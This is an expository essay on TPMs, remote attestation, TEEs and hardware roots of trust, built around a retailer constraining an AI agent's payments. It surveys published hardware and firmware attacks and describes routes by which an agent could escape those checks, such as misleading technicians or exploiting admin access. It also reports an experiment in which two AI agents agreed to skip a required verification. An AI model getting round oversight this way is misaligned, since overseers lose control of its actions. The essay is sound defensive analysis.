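In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) disturbed the power supply of AMD processors to extract the secret that protects everything a firmware TPM stores. The attack took two to three hours with the machine and less than $200 of equipment, and nobody can repair existing chips against it. They concluded that separate TPM chips were safer for keys that must never leave the TPM. Two of them later recommended TPMs inside the processor because of the reset attack, so neither type is better against every attacker.

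*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, November 2026) describes another weakness in firmware TPMs. These TPMs have no permanent memory, so the machine stores their state, encrypted, on the flash chip that holds the firmware. An attacker can't read the saved state but may be able to replace it with an older copy, which also restores the old count of wrong PINs. Newer flash chips have counters that are meant to expose such a swap. But AMD's firmware didn't check that the counter had gone up, and Winbond's flash chips leaked the key that authenticates the counter. Two AMD desktops without these counters accepted the old copy.

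Rolling back the count of wrong guesses weakens the PIN that was supposed to make up for the registers' other flaws. After 32 wrong guesses, the documented default allows one new guess every ten minutes, so trying all million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. By rolling back the count at each restart, the researchers managed 34 guesses a minute on an Intel laptop, enough to try every PIN in 20 days. The attack does not forge a start-up record, because the registers start afresh at every restart.

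Repairs have only begun. In January 2025 the researchers told Winbond that its chips were vulnerable, and in February 2026 they told AMD about the missing check. According to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026), AMD confirmed its flaw on 17 November and planned fixes for most affected chips by February 2027. Ferreira (2026) reports in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* that machines with the Winbond chips need new hardware.

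The retailer's agent has administrator rights but can't physically touch the server, so it mostly can't carry out the cheap attacks that use cables and circuit boards. It could have used the sleep flaw or the timing flaw, but both have fixes. Premise 4 is therefore fairly strong against the agent acting alone on a fully updated server. It is much weaker against anyone who can open the case, including a technician the agent has misled.

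Requiring a director to type a long passphrase at every restart would help with that. Jacob and colleagues found that BitLocker uses the passphrase in the encryption, so a strong one still protects the disk after the TPM has failed. They consider it impractical for servers in general to need a person at every restart. It seems reasonable for one gate that restarts a few times a year, though it would give the directors another reason to put off updates.

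### From a known file to known behaviour

A TPM receives each measurement before the code runs, so the record shows what the machine loaded, not what the program did afterwards. Han and colleagues credit this point to a 2007 assessment by Evan Sparks. If an intruder takes over the genuine gate an hour after it starts, the register will still hold 87. TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker* (2026) describes a method that uses only software shipped with Windows, so a list of approved programs is little help against it. *Peacock* (2026) proposes observing firmware while it runs, which would address part of the problem but add another component to the TCB.

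The directors can still learn a lot about the gate's behaviour from its hash. If somebody has proved that a particular file never pays above the daily ceiling, a matching hash shows that the proof applies to the file the machine loaded, within the proof's assumptions.

The directors could measure the agent too, by hashing the file of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The hash would show whether the agent is still the model they tested or somebody had replaced it, for example with a stronger one. But nobody can prove from the weights a statement such as "this model will not look for another route to the bank". The directors have only test results, which cover the situations the testers tried. The hash would not reveal a model that behaves well in tests but badly when it sees a real opportunity, because its weights are the same in both cases.

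You also can't tell how much two models differ by comparing their hashes. The hash changes completely whether someone adjusts one weight slightly, which very likely leaves the model's answers the same, or trains the model for a short period, which could change the agent's behavior a great deal.

The agent's actions depend on its instructions, its tools and the notes it keeps from earlier work, as well as on its weights. The directors could measure the instructions and tools, but the notes change every day, so there is no approved value to compare them with.

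## Remote attestation: proving to someone elsewhere what is running

The server's start-up record is useful to the directors only if they can read it from their office. The TPM may hold the right value, 87 in the toy example, but an intruder who has altered the gate could also send 87 over the network. Premise 5 therefore requires evidence that such an intruder could neither fabricate nor reuse from last week. The technique for this is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what its machine is running and someone elsewhere checks it.

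### One exchange, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for attestation in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document is informational, so nobody is obliged to follow it. It defines these roles, among others:

| Role | Task | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The gate's server |
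| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A small computer in the directors' office |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The bank |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to expect | The directors, using the gate they approved |

The document gives the example of a bank whose systems refuse to deal with a machine not known to be in a good state. Suppose the retailer's bank wants a new attestation result every morning before it accepts payments.

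1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's TPM signs the nonce together with its register values. The server returns the signature, the values and the event log.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key, which the manufacturer has certified. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the register values with the reference values.
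4. If everything matches, the verifier signs a result that expires that night, and the server forwards it to the bank.
5. The bank checks the verifier's signature and the expiry time, and decides whether to accept payments.

The verifier's rule is:

- accept ⇔ the chip's signature on (nonce, registers) is valid ∧ the nonce is the one just sent ∧ the registers equal the reference values

An altered gate fails the last condition, because the register holds 1 instead of 87. If the intruder changes the 1 to 87 in the message, the signature no longer matches. Replaying last week's answer also fails, because its signature is valid but it contains the wrong nonce. If the intruder had saved a million old answers, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matched one of them would be about 3 in 10^33.

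Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because the server carries a signed result to the bank much as a traveller carries a passport. In their background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier to check. In both models the bank refuses by default, so a missing result stops payments.

### Old measurements, borrowed answers and altered lists

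A correct nonce shows that the signature is new, but the measurements may be old. If the server last started in March, a challenge in September returns the measurements from March. The directors would have to restart the gate to get new ones.

A second weakness is that an altered gate could forward the challenge to a server running the approved gate and return that server's answer as its own. The usual defence is for the approved gate to create a new key pair when it starts and have the chip include a hash of the public key in the signed statement. The bank then accepts only payments signed with the matching private key, which the altered gate doesn't have.

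Whoever can edit the verifier's list of reference values can make it accept any program, so the retailer's agent must not administer the computer in the directors' office. Keeping the list current is hard even for honest administrators, because firmware updates change the expected values and few manufacturers publish the new ones. In a 2025 survey by the research company IDC, 84 per cent of the organisations named checking attestations as a top challenge in adopting this kind of technology.

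### Protecting a gate on a rented machine

If the retailer rents its server, the cloud company's hypervisor runs beneath the gate and can normally read the bank credentials from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor-protected area meant to prevent this. Intel's older version, SGX, protects part of a program. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so the retailer could run its gate inside one without rewriting the gate's code.

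Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's version works:

1. A small separate processor on the AMD chip creates an encryption key for the virtual machine. Other software never sees this key.
2. As the virtual machine loads, the small processor hashes its initial contents to get a measurement.
3. The chip encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data.
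4. A table in the hardware records which virtual machine owns each block of memory, and the chip consults it whenever software uses that memory.
5. On request, the small processor signs a report containing the measurement. Its signing key comes from a secret that AMD fixed in the chip at the factory, and AMD's certificates vouch for it.

The ownership table matters because encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from restoring an old block of memory. At the retailer, that block might contain this morning's running total. The hypervisor couldn't read it, but restoring it could erase €40,000 of payments from the gate's total and allow the daily ceiling to be spent twice.

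A TEE removes the hypervisor, the cloud company's management software and its other customers from the trusted computing base (TCB), but not the chip maker. Asad and colleagues write that such a deployment "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

A TEE also doesn't guarantee that the gate keeps running. The cloud company can switch it off at any time, but that only stops payments. The hypervisor could cause a worse problem because it also carries the gate's network traffic, so it could let payments out while holding back the directors' stop order. The directors could still stop payments by telling their own verifier to issue no more daily results, since the bank will refuse payments once the last result expires. With hourly results, that takes an hour at most.

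The protective layer can have flaws of its own. Intel's design places its own software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the protected machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw that might let a malicious virtual machine read the module's memory one bit at a time. An agent that rented a protected machine on the same processor as the gate could try this.

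### Extending attestation to GPUs

Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, which a CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) does not cover. Nvidia has therefore added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs, which works only alongside a CPU that has its own TEE. *C8s* (2026) calls the CPU "the attestation trust anchor" in that arrangement.

A verifier has to check two signed statements, one from the processor's manufacturer and one from the GPU's. On an Intel machine, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), these are a TDX statement about the virtual machine and an Nvidia statement about the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain is verified. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the model's weights, the user's prompts and the answers then stay protected in GPU memory and on the links between chips.

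The previous generation, Nvidia's H100, protected less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that it encrypts traffic to and from the main processor but leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, criticizes Nvidia for disclosing so little about the protection that outsiders have trouble judging how good it is.

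### AI services that outsiders can check

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes every production version of the server software in a public log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks that the server's attested measurements match an entry in the log, and it won't communicate with a server that fails. Apple also provides a virtual research environment where anyone can run and study the server software.

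Outsiders can therefore look for flaws in the software that Apple says it uses. If the phones check as described, Apple also can't secretly send one customer's requests to servers running a special version, because phones would reject a version missing from the log. But Apple makes the server chips, publishes the reference values and writes the iPhone software that does the checking, so it fills nearly every role defined in RFC 9334. Outsiders have to take Apple's word that the chips report honestly and that nobody has tampered with the servers.

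Confer, an AI chat service from Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, also processes conversations inside a TEE and uses attestation to assure users that the company running the service can't read them.

Customers of the big public clouds can check less. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares them. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines as a finished program without the source code, so a customer can confirm that Google's intended file is running but can't easily find out what it does. Microsoft has published the source code of the layer beneath its customers' systems, but nobody outside can confirm that the running copy comes from that code. On either cloud, the retailer could attest its gate, but the gate would run on some software that the directors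 could recognise but couldn't inspect.

### Three attacks through the memory slots

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that obtained secrets from TEEs or altered their memory. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and its slot. They succeed because of a trade-off in how server chips encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker reading the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

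Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, says Intel gave up the stronger scheme when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

The WireTap attack, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, works on servers with the older DDR4 memory, using a device that passively observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that second-hand parts for the device cost less than $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers obtained a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

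Battering RAM, published at the same time, also affects DDR4 servers, but its device can interfere with memory traffic as well as read it. The device costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. It passes as ordinary hardware until the attacker switches it on, then redirects protected memory addresses so that the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or restore old data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It would again let an attacker restore an old value of the gate's running total, which the ownership table was supposed to prevent.

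In October 2025 Chuang and colleagues attacked the faster DDR5 memory used in newer servers, on recent Intel and AMD processors, with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They took attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel considered them fully patched. With such a key they could sign a statement that any computer was a protected Intel machine running any software they chose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that one forged statement contained nonsensical measurements and still passed with the highest rating.

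The attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation, though Chuang and colleagues did not break the GPU itself. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and their forged processor statement made the combination look right. They could then pass Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no TEE protection. This is the borrowed answer described earlier. Tying the evidence to a key did not prevent it, because they could forge the statement meant to link the two.

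AMD's newest chips have a feature that hides even the encrypted data from the hypervisor. The feature did not stop this attack, because the data still crosses the wires to the memory modules. The researchers extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of these chips.

### Whose server the attacker has to open

To carry out TEE.fail, an attacker must open a server, fit the device and control the operating system. Estimates of the time needed range from three to about fifteen minutes. Keeping the retailer's server in a locked room does not guarantee that the retailer is safe.

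But the chip that signs the statement need not be in the retailer's server. An attacker could buy a similar machine second-hand, extract its key at home and use it to sign a statement that the approved gate is running, while an altered gate runs somewhere else. If the directors' verifier accepts any genuine Intel chip, the evidence is only as secure as the least protected chip that Intel still vouches for, even if the retailer's server room is locked.

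The directors can close this gap easily because they have only one gate. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that accept only devices whose keys they have stored, and owners who endorse only the machines they possess. The directors could record the identity of the gate's chip on the day they install it and reject every other chip. An attacker would then have to get into the room that holds the gate. Chuang and colleagues recommend the same kind of list for machines in places known to be physically secure.

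Revoking stolen keys helps much less. As a demonstration, the researchers put a program online that used a genuine Intel key to produce fake attestations. Intel updated its revocation lists and asked customers to check that their copies dated from after 9 November 2025, twelve days after the attack became public. A verifier with an older stored copy would keep accepting the fakes. Intel also can't revoke a stolen key it doesn't know about, and a thief has good reason to hide the theft.

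### The chip makers' reply

Intel wrote in a short security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fixes. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm, whose TEE design might be vulnerable to Battering RAM, also said its guarantees do not cover physical access.

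This position is defensible. The companies had excluded physical attacks in their documents before anyone published these attacks. Their products are mainly for large data centres, where armed guards, cameras and fingerprint readers keep strangers away from the machines. It is also hard for a processor to protect wires and memory modules that other companies make. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption with a software update, so a repair would require new chips.

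Critics object that staff in those data centres can open the machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". People use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the company running the machine. Asad and colleagues acknowledge the oddity of a threat model in which users distrust the operator of the hypervisor but trust the keeper of the hardware, when both are usually the same cloud company.

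KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard, and warns that the attack leaves no trace. The Ritual engineer is less concerned about large data centres, because somebody has to bring in the equipment, fit it to a working server and collect the results, so several people are likely to know. The engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as calling the attempt to remove the host from the trust boundary "a bad one". She thinks the technology's real value is in making forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

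How much the exclusion matters depends on whom the directors want to constrain. If they want to constrain the agent, and the company's own staff look after the server, the chip makers' position is mostly adequate, because the agent can't install a circuit board itself. But an agent that runs servers has good reasons to order parts and write instructions for technicians, and a technician who replaces a memory module on its instructions may not know what else is in the package. The directors therefore need a rule that nobody opens the gate's server on the agent's instructions alone.

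The exclusion matters much more if the party to be constrained runs the building. An AI developer might promise a regulator that its data centre runs only approved models, and offer attestations as evidence. But the developer would have unlimited time alone with the chips that sign the attestations, and could easily afford equipment costing $1,000. An AI system that had won over the developer's management, or that directed its maintenance staff, would be in the same position. In these cases, a signature from a chip in the other party's possession is weak evidence, so the regulator needs inspectors, seals or cameras at the site.

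### An attack that needs no physical access

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys on EPYC Milan, the first generation of server processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed these keys so that a break-in through old firmware would not compromise newer versions. Each firmware version gets a secret computed from the next higher one, starting from a root secret in the chip:

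- secret for version v = hash(secret for version v + 1)

Version 9 of the firmware can compute the secret for version 8, but it would have to reverse the hash function to get the secret for version 10. An intruder who breaks version 9 therefore can't sign as version 10 or fool a verifier that requires it. This protection depends on keeping the root secret hidden, because anyone who reads it can compute all the others. Shen and Qin obtained the root secret, so they could sign as any version, including ones AMD had not yet written. A firmware update can't restore confidence in a chip whose root secret has been exposed.

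The attacker needs full control of the machine's host software and the ability to replace its firmware, which a management controller can provide. TEEs are supposed to withstand such an attacker, so the companies' exclusion of physical attacks does not apply. The retailer's agent would have the necessary access if it administered the host running the gate. Accepting only the chip the directors had recorded would not help if the agent had broken that chip.

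AMD briefly acknowledged one of the underlying flaws in 2021, without technical details, but nobody had publicly exploited it before Shen and Qin. They reported their first attack to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. They reported the second, which reaches the root secret, on 8 April. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so the directors can avoid it by refusing that generation.

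Another 2026 attack, TDXRay, threatens privacy more than control. Researchers from UC San Diego, the German security institute CISPA and Google reconstructed, word for word, what users had typed to a language model inside an Intel TDX machine. They did this by observing the program's pattern of memory use, without breaking any encryption. This is a serious problem for services like Confer, which promise that the operator can't read conversations. It matters less for the gate's rules, which don't need to be secret, but the gate's keys do.

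### Proving where a machine stands

Better memory encryption needs new chips, and *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) calls waiting for them unrealistic. Most countermeasures so far try to establish who has custody of a machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines, in a form that covers TEEs from different manufacturers.

Intel has published a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement. The company that runs a server signs a statement that it controls that machine, and a verifier checks the statement together with the chip's evidence. If the owner resets the machine's identity, for example because its key may have been stolen, old endorsements stop working. In the post, the Ritual engineer calls Intel's scheme the most important near-term development but notes that its software had not been released and that AMD had announced nothing equivalent.

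Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, relies instead on people to confirm that a particular chip is under a particular provider's control. Flashbots, whose network the TEE.fail researchers had used as a test case, plans to admit only machines that are provably in approved data centres. According to the Ritual engineer's post, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so.

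These schemes add a named organisation or person who vouches for the room, but they don't make the chips any harder to attack. They still rely on trust in people as well as mathematics. This suits the retailer quite well, since the directors want people in charge anyway and can visit one server room.

The retailer could also run two gates in buildings that belong to different companies, on chips from different manufacturers, and have the bank require both signatures on each payment. An attacker would then have to compromise both gates, but payments would stop whenever either gate failed. If each gate is available 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both are available 99.8 per cent of the time, so the retailer would have about twice as many hours without payments as with one gate.

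### Whether attestation can anchor trust in an agent

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes TEEs, makes a larger claim for attestation. In *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here's where to start*, published on the group's site, Martinez writes that for an autonomous system without human oversight, "attestation is the architectural trust anchor". She argues that companies need to know whether the environment running their AI has been compromised, and that they can use attestation to find out before they hand over any sensitive data.

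This is largely right about the environment, within the limits that the attacks have exposed. An agent in a verified TEE is harder for a cloud employee or another customer to tamper with. But the directors also worry about an agent that nobody has tampered with, and a matching hash can't reveal an aim that their tests missed. A TEE would even protect an agent with such an aim from outside inspection.

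Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, call this the behavioral attestation problem. They point out that attesting a program amounts to attesting its behaviour when the code is fixed and the program's path through it is fully determined. An AI agent doesn't meet this condition, because its actions emerge from a reasoning process that nobody can specify in advance. The gate, with its short list of fixed rules, comes much closer, so the directors learn far more from attesting the gate than from attesting the agent.

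The agent also should not decide whether attestation is necessary. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by other researchers in which two AI agents had instructions to verify each other's identity before working together. In one run, they agreed that one of them would not verify the other, apparently because the language models treated the policy as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that the check has to be in ordinary software outside the model. The retailer has put it there by leaving the decision to the verifier and the bank.

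They also suggest, as a speculative extension, measuring an agent's tools along with its program at the start of each session. A verifier could then confirm that the agent had exactly the approved tools, if the list stayed fixed until the session ended. This would give some information about what the agent can do, which a hash of its weights does not. But approved tools can be harmful in combination. The retailer might allow its agent one tool for reading supplier contracts and another for sending email, and the agent could use both to send one supplier's prices to a competitor.

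## Compromises of the hardware and keys underneath

The server attests the gate by signing with a key that AMD or Intel put into its chip before the retailer bought it. Premise 6 assumes that, at this lowest layer, the processor enforces its privilege levels, the chips keep their private keys secret, and nobody can forge a signature. The directors can't test these assumptions on the running machine, but they can look at how similar hardware and keys have failed before, who could exploit the failures, and whether anybody could repair them.

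### What is at the bottom

When a chip powers on, it first runs its boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds into the chip's circuits. After that, nobody can change it, not even the manufacturer.

The boot ROM is the same in every chip of a given model, so chip makers store values that differ between machines in fuses, tiny links that a factory can burn through to record a 0 or a 1 permanently. Some fuses hold secret keys, and others hold the hash of a public key, which takes less room than the key and identifies it just as well.

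Intel's Boot Guard, the check beneath Secure Boot on many machines, combines fuses with two companies' signing keys:

1. The processor runs a module that Intel has signed.
2. The module hashes the computer maker's public key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses.
3. If the two match, the module uses that key to check a chain of signed files, the last of which vouches for the first part of the firmware.
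4. That part of the firmware runs, and Secure Boot can begin.

Many machines also contain separate processors with power over the main one. Intel builds one called the Converged Security and Management Engine into its chipsets, which connect the main processor to disks and other devices. It loads the firmware of other components and often serves as the machine's TPM. Most servers also have a management controller, which can restart them or reinstall their operating systems remotely.

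### A root that nobody can change and a root that somebody can

For each of these parts, designers must decide whether anyone can change it after the sale. If nobody can, no attacker can install an altered version, but any flaw remains until the owner scraps the chip. If the manufacturer can issue updates, it can repair flaws, but an attacker who steals its signing key or gets past the signature check can install their own root of trust.

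The choice between an unchangeable root and an updatable one depends partly on how quickly failures can be repaired, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an unchangeable root has a 10 per cent chance that somebody finds a serious flaw during its ten-year life. If the discovery is equally likely at any time, it leaves the machine exposed for five years on average, so the expected exposure is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years. Suppose an updatable root has a 5 per cent chance each year of a leaked key or a faulty check, and each failure takes r years to repair. Over the same ten years, its expected exposure is about 10 × 0.05 × r, or r/2 years. With these figures, the updatable root has the lower expected exposure only if repairs take less than a year.

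The comparison understates the risk of updatable roots, because an intruder who replaces one before the repair comes out may keep control afterward. Most chips also combine the two designs, using a fixed program to check a larger updatable one, so they can fail in both ways.

### Permanent flaws in Apple's and Intel's chips

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for CERT/CC, explain that it affects iPhones from the 4S to the X and lets an attacker run any code on them. The attacker has to connect the phone to a computer as it starts, and the changes disappear at the next restart. Without the owner's PIN or fingerprint, the attacker can't read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's keys. Replacing the phone is the only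 certain remedy. TechSpot reports that people later used checkm8 to get past the security chips in some Macs.

The iPhone 11, which went on sale a week before checkm8 became public, has a newer chip without that flaw but with a different one. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which affects Apple's A12 and A13 chips and, like checkm8, requires physical access. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), the bug appears to be in the USB controller hardware, not in Apple's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* identifies the controller as a Synopsys design. The chips Apple has introduced since 2020 seem to be safe because their boot ROM restricts which memory the controller can reach, but Apple went on launching products with the older chips, including a monitor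 in March 2022. Apple can't fix the flaw in devices it has already sold, including the iPhone 11, which still receives new versions of iOS.

This could matter to the retailer if the finance director approves rule changes on an iPhone 11. Her signing key could be in the Secure Enclave, which usbliter8 does not directly compromise, although Paradigm Shift warns that usbliter8 opens wider ways to attack the Enclave. The software that shows her what she is signing is outside the Enclave. TechSpot reports that altered firmware survives a restart, so somebody who borrowed the phone might be able to return it altered to display one rule and sign another. A newer phone solves the problem for a few hundred euros, but somebody at the company has to know that the old one is vulnerable.

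Intel's permanent flaw, which Intel (2020) describes in a white paper on CVE-2019-0090, affected servers too. After a reset, the management engine's boot ROM took several hundred microseconds to switch on the unit that guards the engine's memory. In that time, some other chipset components could read or write that memory. An attacker first had to control one of those components, for example by breaking into its firmware or by finding a machine that the computer maker had shipped without completing the final lock-down steps. The security company Positive Technologies demonstrated the attack on a machine without that lock-down.

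A successful attacker could steal the chipset key, from which the engine derives its other keys, and the machine's attestation keys. Intel says the attack could also compromise Boot Guard and everything the built-in TPM protects. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* adds that nobody can detect the theft of the chipset key.

Intel has a procedure for replacing attestation keys after a break-in, but it assumes a sound boot ROM. The boot ROM computes a provisioning key that depends on the version of the engine's firmware:

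- provisioning key for version v = HMAC(chipset key, fixed label, v)

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key as input. As with AMD's version secrets, an intruder who breaks into one version of the firmware can't compute the key for the next, so Intel can fix the flaw and send a new attestation key that only the fixed version can unlock. But anyone with the chipset key can compute the provisioning key for every version. Intel acknowledges that after a compromise of the boot ROM, the recovery "cannot be done securely anymore".

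Newer Intel chips switch the memory guard on by default. For older chips, Intel issued firmware that blocks the known ways to reach the flaw. Someone with physical access can reinstall the old firmware unless the chip has a hardware feature that blocks earlier versions. Four of the eight chip families that Intel lists lack this feature, including one used in Intel's Purley servers. The flaw did not affect TXT, Intel's late-launch technology, on machines that used a separate TPM chip.

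A key that many chips share makes such a flaw worse. Intel encrypts each chipset key with another hardware key, and *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020) repeats Positive Technologies' warning that a whole generation of Intel chipsets shares one such key. In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted a similar root key, which encrypts the fuse-based keys of Intel's SGX on the Gemini Lake chip. Unmitigated Risk concludes that hardware roots of trust last only for a limited time, because no update can change a fuse. Gemini Lake is a low-power consumer chip, and nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's current server processors. But the retailer may run a server for ten years, and researchers will keep looking for flaws in its processor throughout that time.

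### A faulty check on AMD's updates

Microcode is a layer of code inside a processor that determines how it carries out each instruction. AMD repairs many processor flaws by issuing new microcode, and a loader in the processor's ROM should accept only patches that AMD has signed. In September 2024 researchers at Google told AMD that the loader would accept other people's patches too.

Nobody had stolen AMD's private key. As with most software signatures, AMD signed a short value computed from the patch rather than the patch itself. According to the Google account that Openwall (2025) reproduces, AMD's loader computed that value with CMAC, which is designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. A secure hash function makes it impractical for anyone to find two files with the same value. CMAC doesn't do this against someone who knows the CMAC key, and every processor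 that checks patches has to contain that key. An attacker could therefore produce a malicious patch with the same value as a genuine one, and AMD's real signature would be valid for both.

AMD says an attacker needed administrator rights on the machine to exploit the flaw, and could use it to break SEV-SNP's protection of a virtual machine. The retailer would rely on that protection if it ran its gate on a rented AMD server. A cloud company's employee or an AI agent that administered the host could have had those rights.

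Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD delivered the first fixes to computer makers 79 days later, on 13 December, and announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. Google withheld the technical details until 5 March. In April, AMD added its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list of affected processors.

The flaw was in permanent code, but AMD could repair it because the firmware can load a corrected check into the processor early in each startup. The repair depends on the computer maker, which has to issue new firmware for each model. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update can't fully fix the problem. AMD's newer microcode also uses a new signature format, which a machine with old firmware can't verify. Linux gives such a machine the last version it can accept, from October 2025. If the computer maker no longer issues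 firmware for a model, its owners keep the flaw and also miss AMD's later repairs for other flaws.

A verifier can tell from the SEV-SNP attestation report whether a machine has the repair, so the directors would not have to rely on the cloud company to tell them. But Shen and Qin's later attack lets an intruder forge that report on the Milan generation.

### Signing keys on the internet

In 2023, extortionists began publishing data they had stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. Binarly (2025) found four private Boot Guard keys in the data, which affected 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware updates, which affected 57 products. It also found another Intel-related key that 14 devices from several manufacturers relied on.

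Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* quotes Intel's reply that computer makers generate these keys, which are not Intel's own signing keys. That is correct, but it does not help the owners, because Boot Guard accepts the computer maker's key by design. The article also quotes an Intel white paper that calls the policies in the fuses "unalterable for the lifetime of a platform". Intel meant this as an advantage, and it was one until the leak. MSI could then generate a new key, but it could not make the machines it had already sold accept it or reject the old one. PKfail, the sample-key failure in Secure Boot, was easier to repair because that key was in storage that a firmware update could rewrite.

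An attacker with a leaked Boot Guard key still has to write altered firmware to the target machine, which usually takes physical access or another flaw. But the leak removed the check that should have stopped that firmware from running if the other defenses failed, and the machine's owner would see no sign that the check no longer worked.

Keys can also leak without being stolen. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) reports that Clevo, a laptop manufacturer, shipped private Boot Guard keys inside its firmware update packages. Binarly found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that used these keys. The security of those devices depended on how carefully Clevo packaged its updates, which their owners could hardly have known.

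### The computer beside the server

*Lights Out*, a review Moore presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, calls a management controller "an always-on server attached to your server". A single login gives access to the server's keyboard, its power switch and the disk image it starts from. The controller runs whenever the server is plugged in and has its own storage, so reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't remove an intruder from the controller. Replacing the controller's firmware may not work either. In 2021 researchers described a malicious program in HPE's controllers that survived by faking the upgrade meant to remove it. Whoever runs the controllers in a hall full of AI servers can restart every machine and change what it loads.

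Supermicro, a large supplier of AI servers, needed three attempts to fix one weakness in its controllers. Researchers at Nvidia had found that a controller could accept malicious firmware as an update, because the signature check took its list of parts to check from the uploaded file itself. An attacker with administrator access to the controller could gain lasting control of it and of the server's main operating system.

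Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly bypassed it and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro fixed both problems in September, and Binarly bypassed both fixes in October. Supermicro released the final versions of the fixes in January 2026. By the rough calculation above, an updatable root loses its advantage over a fixed one when repairs take a year.

Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, confirms that the final repairs work, but has two reservations. Supermicro kept signing with the same key, so the old flawed versions still have valid signatures, and only a different check keeps them out. On one of the two boards Ivanov examined, the new check runs in the controller's ordinary operating system, whereas the old one ran in a better protected area, so somebody with full control of the controller could bypass the new check.

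That board also has a feature that Supermicro sells as a root of trust. Ivanov had reported in September 2025 that it checked only the bootloader when the controller started, so a controller with an altered kernel passed. A buyer who required a root of trust would have got the feature without most of the protection.

Moore measured how many management devices an attacker could take over without a password. The count covered 125,430 devices on the public internet and 130,448 on companies' internal networks. Nearly all of the internal devices were server controllers.

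| Open to an attacker without a password | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Through flaws known before the review | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Including the flaws found in the review | 22.9% | 29.2% |

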